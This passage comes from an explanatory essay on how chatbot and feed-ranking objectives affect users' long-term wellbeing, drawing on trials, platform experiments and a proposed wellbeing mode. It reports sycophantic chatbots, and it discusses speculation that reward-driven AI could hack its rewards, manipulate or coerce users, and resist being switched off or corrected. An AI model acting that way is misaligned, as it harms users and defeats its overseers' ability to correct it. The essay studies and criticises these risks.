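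These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect over four weeks unlikely, but they do not rule out slower effects or serious harm to a few vulnerable people. They also measure only the difference between two kinds of chatbot, so they would not show an effect on wellbeing that both kinds had equally.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group did slightly better and the emotional group about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from benefiting from something else, rather than harming them. Other differences between the two trials could also explain the result, because the researchers did not randomly assign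 people to the trials.

Engagement ratings and attachment both peaked at about 0.5 on a scale from −1 for the coldest chatbot to +1 for the warmest. Training a model on such ratings would therefore encourage warmth up to that point and discourage it beyond. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28. They also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Users' preferences could explain the increase, but the trials cannot confirm this because they varied a model's behaviour directly, without retraining it on approval.

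### Companions and loneliness

Chatbots whose main purpose is companionship may give lonely people some relief, as De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Losey (2024), in *Loneliness Pandemic*, summarises a comparison by De Freitas and colleagues in which chatting with an AI reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did, and about as much as chatting online with a person. This shows that talking to a chatbot can be better for a lonely person than some other ways of spending the time.

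Research on regular users is less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Living with AI Companions* that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and that less interaction with other people accounts for the link. But people who already see little of others may be more likely to take up a companion, so the finding doesn't show whether the companionship or the low social contact came first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, note the same problem with a separate 2026 paper on companions by Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

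### Giving up chatbots for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial, modelled on trials in which people left Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 84 per cent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations collected.

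Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who gave up AI than among those who gave it up for a day. The first group also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt that they had more social support (0.10). The trial found no significant effect on time spent working, emotional state or broader measures of psychological wellbeing.

When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42 per cent of the answers described an improvement and about the same share described little or no change. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would normally have asked an AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Asking someone for a recipe takes longer than asking a chatbot, but it often leads to a conversation about other things.

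The effect did not depend on how much people used AI each day before the trial, which is hard to explain if time with the chatbot was displacing time with other people. The effect was larger among people with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day.

Two weeks after the trial, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations, and people who had given up AI also reported feeling more competent and autonomous. Competence and autonomy are two of the three psychological needs that Deci and Ryan proposed, and loneliness is closely related to the third. These participants said they were still using AI less, but records from the people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in use. It is therefore unclear why the loneliness effect lasted. Participants may have kept habits they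 formed during the trial, or they may have answered in line with what they thought the trial had done for them.

Other features of the trial also call for caution:

- Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and may have expected to feel more sociable as a result.
- Everyone was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depended on it heavily were probably less likely to take part.
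- About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results.

The lack of an effect on broader wellbeing fits the results of Kirk and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that found limited evidence of changes in wellbeing, although its title reports that sycophantic AI "makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". If that finding holds up, sycophancy could damage people's relationships before their scores on general measures of wellbeing change.

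The finding that a companion chatbot relieves loneliness is compatible with the finding that a general assistant increases it, because the studies compare chatbots with different things. A person can feel less lonely spending an evening with a chatbot than watching videos, but two weeks of regular use can still leave her lonelier if it replaces the small requests that keep her in touch with family and colleagues.

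The deactivation trial is not evidence that training on approval caused this loneliness. Participants asked other people for recipes because the chatbot was unavailable, and a chatbot trained only to give accurate recipes could have replaced the same conversations. As with feed ranking, isolating the effect of the training objective would take a trial that changed only that objective. OpenAI already gives some users a different version before many releases, so it could run such a trial by following both groups for longer and asking about their friendships as well as their opinion of the replies.

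## Objectives meant to serve long-term wellbeing

The argument against narrow objectives fails if something corrects the problem in time. A company could train its software on a better objective, notice that its current one is doing harm and change it, or lose its users to a rival that serves them better. Platforms have some evidence that they benefit from patience, because several changes that reduced use in the first few weeks increased it later. But most of the experiments that also measured general wellbeing found no change in it, and a detailed 2026 proposal for training chatbots on long-term wellbeing is still untested.

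### Counting use months later

In 2012 YouTube stopped optimising for clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks fell at first, but retention, meaning how regularly people choose to come back, rose in the long run. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues describe this and similar experiments in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), drawing on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and on public and leaked documents.

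YouTube later gave a lower rank to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users, removing some of the terms in its ranking formula that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so an ordinary test could easily have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

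Notifications follow a similar pattern. When Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year, their use of the site fell at first but ended up higher. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had substantially cut its notifications, by choosing those most likely to make a difference, with no decline in engagement.

These results count against premise 4, since even a company that cares only about use has a reason to remove some of what annoys people. But retention is still a proxy for wellbeing. A company that tracks it would record a loss when a learner becomes fluent and deletes her language app, and a success when she keeps up her streak out of habit.

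A longer horizon can also serve somebody other than the user. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes software that the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained to estimate the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. Revenue rose by 38.64 per cent on a live-streaming feed where the stated aim was to optimise it. In a separate test on short videos, weekly retention rose by 0.021 per cent. Neither figure measures whether viewers were glad to have spent the money or time.

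*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Spotify's approach, which combines a model that predicts whether someone will briefly try an item with a "stickiness" model that predicts how strong a listening habit they will form. Its designers assume that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by building such habits. That seems reasonable for a favourite podcast, but habit formation is also one of the two parts of Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's definition of digital addiction, so the strength of a habit cannot show whether it is a good one.

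### Which decision deserves the credit

A developer could try to reward the outcome itself, such as whether the learner can talk with her husband's parents after a year. The software would have made hundreds of decisions by then and would have to work out which had helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose the app chooses between an easy exercise and a harder one on each of 200 evenings. Each harder exercise adds 0.02 points to a learner's score on a speaking test at the end of the year, and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect in a standard statistical test with two equal groups, engineers need about (5.6 × 10 / effect)² learners in total. They would need about 7.8 million learners to detect the effect of one evening's choice, but only about 200 to detect the 4-point effect of choosing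 the harder exercise every evening.

It is therefore much easier to tell which of two objectives works better than to tell which decisions caused the difference. But a trial of whole objectives produces only one result after a year, and training requires a signal for individual decisions.

Engineers usually settle for measures that are available sooner than long-term retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses people's behavior soon after a recommendation, including "rabbit hole" browsing and negative reactions. These signals are far more plentiful than data on who returns months later, but they are proxies for retention, which is itself a proxy for long-term wellbeing.

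Anderson and colleagues suggest training a value model, a program that predicts from the conversation so far how it will eventually turn out. Suppose the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the learner will be glad of the conversation in six months. A candid reply about the family dinner raises the prediction to 60 per cent and a flattering one lowers it to 45 per cent, so the chatbot gains 0.10 for the first and loses 0.05 for the second. The chatbot gets this signal immediately, without waiting six months for the outcome.

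Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 method can add intermediate rewards of this kind without changing which behaviour is best, as long as the real outcome still counts towards the reward. Mistaken predictions then slow learning but do not change its target. If a developer replaces the outcome with the predictions, which is tempting when few people answer a survey six months later, the chatbot can earn reward from conversations that only look as if they will end well. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the method helps with credit assignment but does not determine which outcome to predict.

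### Asking people later

Surveys are the most direct way to learn whether people were glad of the time they spent. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Only a small fraction of users see each survey, so software predicts how the rest would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in actual answers.

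People also answer differently depending on whether a platform asks if they like a post or if it is good for the world. On five-point scales, they rarely give less than a 4. Better surveys can still improve a feed. When Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers in its ranking of political posts for 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

General wellbeing is much harder to shift. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move general wellbeing and other broad outcomes, such as polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the calculation used for the language app, detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 12,500 people, and 0.02 about 78,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction" and found that general wellbeing was no different in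 a group that had gone without the changes for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general wellbeing.

Ranking may matter less to people's lives than its critics suppose. The experiments could also have missed effects, because they changed the feed for some users while everyone else's stayed the same, and an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. Staff at one platform concluded that "a narrow scope works" after they reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it difficult to improve wellbeing in general.

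Regret is a more specific target, and Anderson and colleagues propose comparing whole conversations by how much people regret them afterward. Someone who has just lost three nights' sleep talking to a chatbot can probably report that regret. But regret depends on knowing what went wrong, so the learner who never finds out why her husband's parents stopped inviting her has nothing specific to regret.

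### Several objectives with floors

A developer could reward several measures of a good life instead of looking for a single one, and set a minimum for each need. The earlier model of Spanish and friendships shows how this might work. The learner again starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6.

| Objective | Spanish | Friendships | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Spanish, plus friendships at a tenth of their true weight | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
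| Spanish, plus friendships at half their true weight | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| Spanish, with friendships at 2 or more | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Spanish, with friendships at 3 or more | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Spanish, with friendships at 4 or more | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Leaving friendships out is far worse in this model than undervaluing them. Giving them half the correct weight leaves the learner only 0.17 below the best result. A floor of 3 brings her closer to that result, and none of the floors in the table leaves her worse off than when she began.

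A set point is a target beyond which increasing a measure earns no further reward. If both goods had a set point of 3, the software would earn no more reward by moving the learner from where she started. She would suffer no net harm but would miss the 0.64 she could have gained from the unspent budget. Set points therefore reduce the risk of harm but are likely to leave people with less than they could have gained, and the right target differs from person to person.

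Floors and set points work only for what somebody measures. If the same software also affected the learner's sleep and nobody tracked it, her sleep could fall to its minimum even with a floor under her friendships. Neth argues more generally that doing well on a set of proxies does not protect a good that none of them measures. Once a floor starts to limit what the software can do, it also creates pressure to raise the measured number, even if what it stands for doesn't improve. If an app counts a message to a friend as contact, the easiest way to stay above the floor is to prompt her to send more messages.

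Anderson and colleagues propose training chatbots on helpfulness, support, truthfulness and respect for the user's agency as distinct targets, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. YouTube has used something like a limit, adjusting its recommendations to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of viewers most exposed to it, rather than by the average viewer. This seems sensible wherever a problem affects only a few people.

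### Changing the proxy or stopping

A designer who cannot write down a good objective in advance could start with a flawed one and keep revising it. In the Spanish and friendships model, once the learner has reached (4, 2), moving a little of the budget back to friendships would increase friendships by four times as much as it reduced Spanish. A new proxy that counted friendships would start to reverse their decline.

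Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a procedure. In each state, the designer finds the two goods for which a little more of the budget would add the most and the least to true utility. The system trades only between those two, holding everything else constant, until a different pair takes their place. They prove that this leads to the best attainable state if compactness holds.

Neth objects that the procedure requires information that people used a proxy because they lacked. The designer must be able to measure every good, since any of them may have to enter the proxy. She must also know how much each contributes to true utility, and keep the goods outside the current proxy constant even though she may be unable to observe them. The proof also relies on compactness, which Neth has separate reasons to reject. He still accepts that changing a proxy can help. Duolingo's successive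 measures of learning are a modest example.

A less demanding remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and start again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but the guarantees are weaker. Repeating the process may never lead to the best state, and even the first step could make things worse.

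Even this modest knowledge can be useless if it arrives late. Suppose the learner's total goes from 6 to 6.58, 6, 5.17 and 4.25 at three-month intervals, as in the earlier table. A company that sees each figure immediately will notice the first fall after six months and can stop when her total is 6, where it started. If the figures arrive six months late, the company will notice that fall after a year, when her total is 4.25.

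Neth adds that something else, such as a family illness, may have caused a fall, and the objective might be making it less severe. An institution may also have legal or commercial reasons to keep using the objective. Very capable AI systems might also resist being switched off, though he thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than designing the right proxy for every state.

This remedy worked when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, but in that case the problem appeared almost immediately and had one obvious likely cause. The slow harms that most concern critics of narrow objectives take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a single cause.

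### A wellbeing mode for chatbots

At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed that every provider of large language models offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users would have to choose this mode, and the default would stay as it is. The researchers accept that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and similar work.

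A user of the mode would pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. When the chatbot pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

One example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest assessment, and rating any single reply would not reveal this. The proposed mode would monitor the whole series of conversations for repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep. It might slow the conversation down and point out the pattern, and suggest outside help only if milder steps failed.

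Providers would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only once they had been validated. Critics reply that such data would be noisy and could invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that collection must be voluntary and minimal, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement without auditing its long-term effects.

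A simpler alternative would be to leave the training as it is and add features such as break reminders to the product. They argue that a model trained on short-term approval would keep working against such features. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the mode.

The greatest practical weakness may be that people have to opt in. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. A wellbeing mode that as few people turned on would do little for most users. Prompting can help, and one platform used it to raise the use of its controls as much as tenfold. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people set themselves real limits when offered the tool.

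### Who decides what is good for the user

Making the mode the default would reach more people but strengthen the objection that it is paternalistic. Somebody has to decide what counts as wellbeing. A provider that trains on life satisfaction in effect adopts a different theory of a good life from one that trains on relationships and personal growth. Anderson and colleagues avoid committing to a single theory by tying the chatbot's challenges to the user's stated goals. This works well for a goal such as learning Spanish, but less well when the goal is to win back a former partner who has asked to be left alone.

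They argue, in effect, that a system should almost never overrule a person's present wish. If the learner has asked for a coach but one evening wants a finished translation of a message to her husband's parents, the chatbot may suggest that she try it herself first, but it should translate if she insists. They also cite research on reactance, the tendency to resist heavy-handed guidance, which adds a practical reason for restraint to the moral one.

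Letting people switch the coach off instantly protects them from an overbearing machine, but it makes the mode weakest when they most need it. Someone who has stopped sleeping because of an absorbing conversation can turn the coach off in a second. People could not immediately override most of the phone limits that reduced use. As a compromise, users could decide in advance how long an override should take. The conflict would then be between two of the user's own wishes, and the company would not have to take a side.

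Earlier wishes aren't always wiser, though. The learner may want the translation because her mother-in-law has just gone into hospital. A short delay that she chose herself, with an exception for emergencies, seems easy to justify. A system that refuses because it judges her present wishes mistaken needs much stronger evidence that it is right, and current measures of wellbeing do not provide it. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and menu design also steer people, and they say somebody should audit these choices too.

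### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the prominent reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of a system's output. They object that human raters usually judge an output before anyone has seen its consequences, like an expert marking a cake recipe without baking it. A grounded reward could instead depend on whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty.

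In this scheme, a user states a goal and a neural network turns measurements into a single reward. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The system could pursue the goal over months or years, including through actions that bring no immediate benefit. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response.

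Such a reward would avoid one fault of approval, because a tutor would gain nothing by flattering a learner who then fails the exam. But teachers under pressure in Kentucky raised scores on the state test far more than scores on a test with no consequences. A tutor rewarded for exam results could do the same by drilling the exam's format, and the learner might pass a written exam but still be unable to follow the conversation at dinner.

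Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control such systems, takes the objection much further in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). A powerful system rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and stop her from turning the system off. If it were rewarded for her Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. If the reward depended on signs of happiness, it could drug people or coerce them into showing those signs.

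User feedback is meant to catch such errors, but Byrnes doubts that it would. Using feedback to weight, say, a hundred measures does not help if a capable system could exploit every possible weighting. And if the feedback is itself the final goal, the system can gain by manipulating the person who gives it. Byrnes accepts that engineers can fix today's failures by switching a system off and changing its reward, but he expects this to stop working once a system can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

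In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that they will probably keep patching the faults they can see. Another commenter expected the patches to work in every case people test, but to fail in a case nobody tested.

Byrnes's predictions assume that a system plans ahead to maximise its reward and that it can defeat its owners. Turner's objection to assuming that training produces such planners applies here too. The risk of teaching to the test depends on neither assumption. Silver does not claim to have solved the problem. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said that safety would need an enormous amount of research.

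### What developers say they optimise for

In August 2025, a little over three months after the flattering update, OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, which says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions without deciding for them.

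In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company argues that its interests match its users' because people it genuinely helps will subscribe for the long term. They may, but people also return out of habit. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and says that advertising belongs in the product only if it adds value.

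Some evidence suggests commercial pressure in the other direction. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise engagement again without bringing back the old problems.

Outsiders cannot easily check statements of this kind, partly because a company has several objectives. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: company-wide headline figures, teams' 6-to-12-month goals, the results used to decide whether to launch a change, and the terms in the ranking formula. A company that judges its teams on daily users could still truthfully say that its formula ignores time spent. OpenAI's statement does not give the weights of its training rewards or report how often people accomplish what they came for.

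Researchers can test how a chatbot behaves, as Cheng and colleagues did, but different objectives could produce the same behaviour. Much of the public evidence on Facebook's internal experiments comes from leaked documents and court cases. Companies have also stated good intentions before. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) said the company had changed its feed to encourage meaningful interactions, even where this reduced engagement in the short term. The company's own survey the next year found no gain in general wellbeing.

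Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, and to publish how often each new version agrees or disagrees with users in the same test scenarios. Outsiders could repeat these tests without access to the training. Checking the disclosures would require an auditor who could see the rewards, launch decisions and staff targets.

### Competition and leaving

People can leave a product that makes their lives worse, and in an open market somebody has a reason to build a better one. This works best for faults that users notice and dislike. The long experiments with clickbait suggest that it can work even when the dislike takes a year or two to show.

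A company can lose business by serving its users' long-term wellbeing when those users prefer what harms them. Users rate flattering chatbots more highly, so a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to one that does not. Similarly, several social media platforms told the workshop that people kept on newest-first feeds spent substantially less time there and returned less often, and that the effect lasted for months or years. On Twitter, users in a newest-first group that began in 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. A company that gave up engagement ranking while its competitors kept it would probably shrink, whether or not its remaining users were better off.

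The option to leave also does not protect people who never used the product. The husband's parents, for example, cannot cancel the learner's subscription to the chatbot that told her she need not apologise. And if all her friends are on a platform, the learner may stay even if she would prefer that it did not exist, as many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study did.

Companies could compete on wellbeing if customers were able to compare it. Someone choosing between two chatbots can try each for an evening and learn which she likes, but not which will leave her with better Spanish or closer friends. Published results from year-long trials would help her choose and give companies a reason to improve their results. The results would also become a target for the companies, so someone else would have to run the trials and keep changing the questions.
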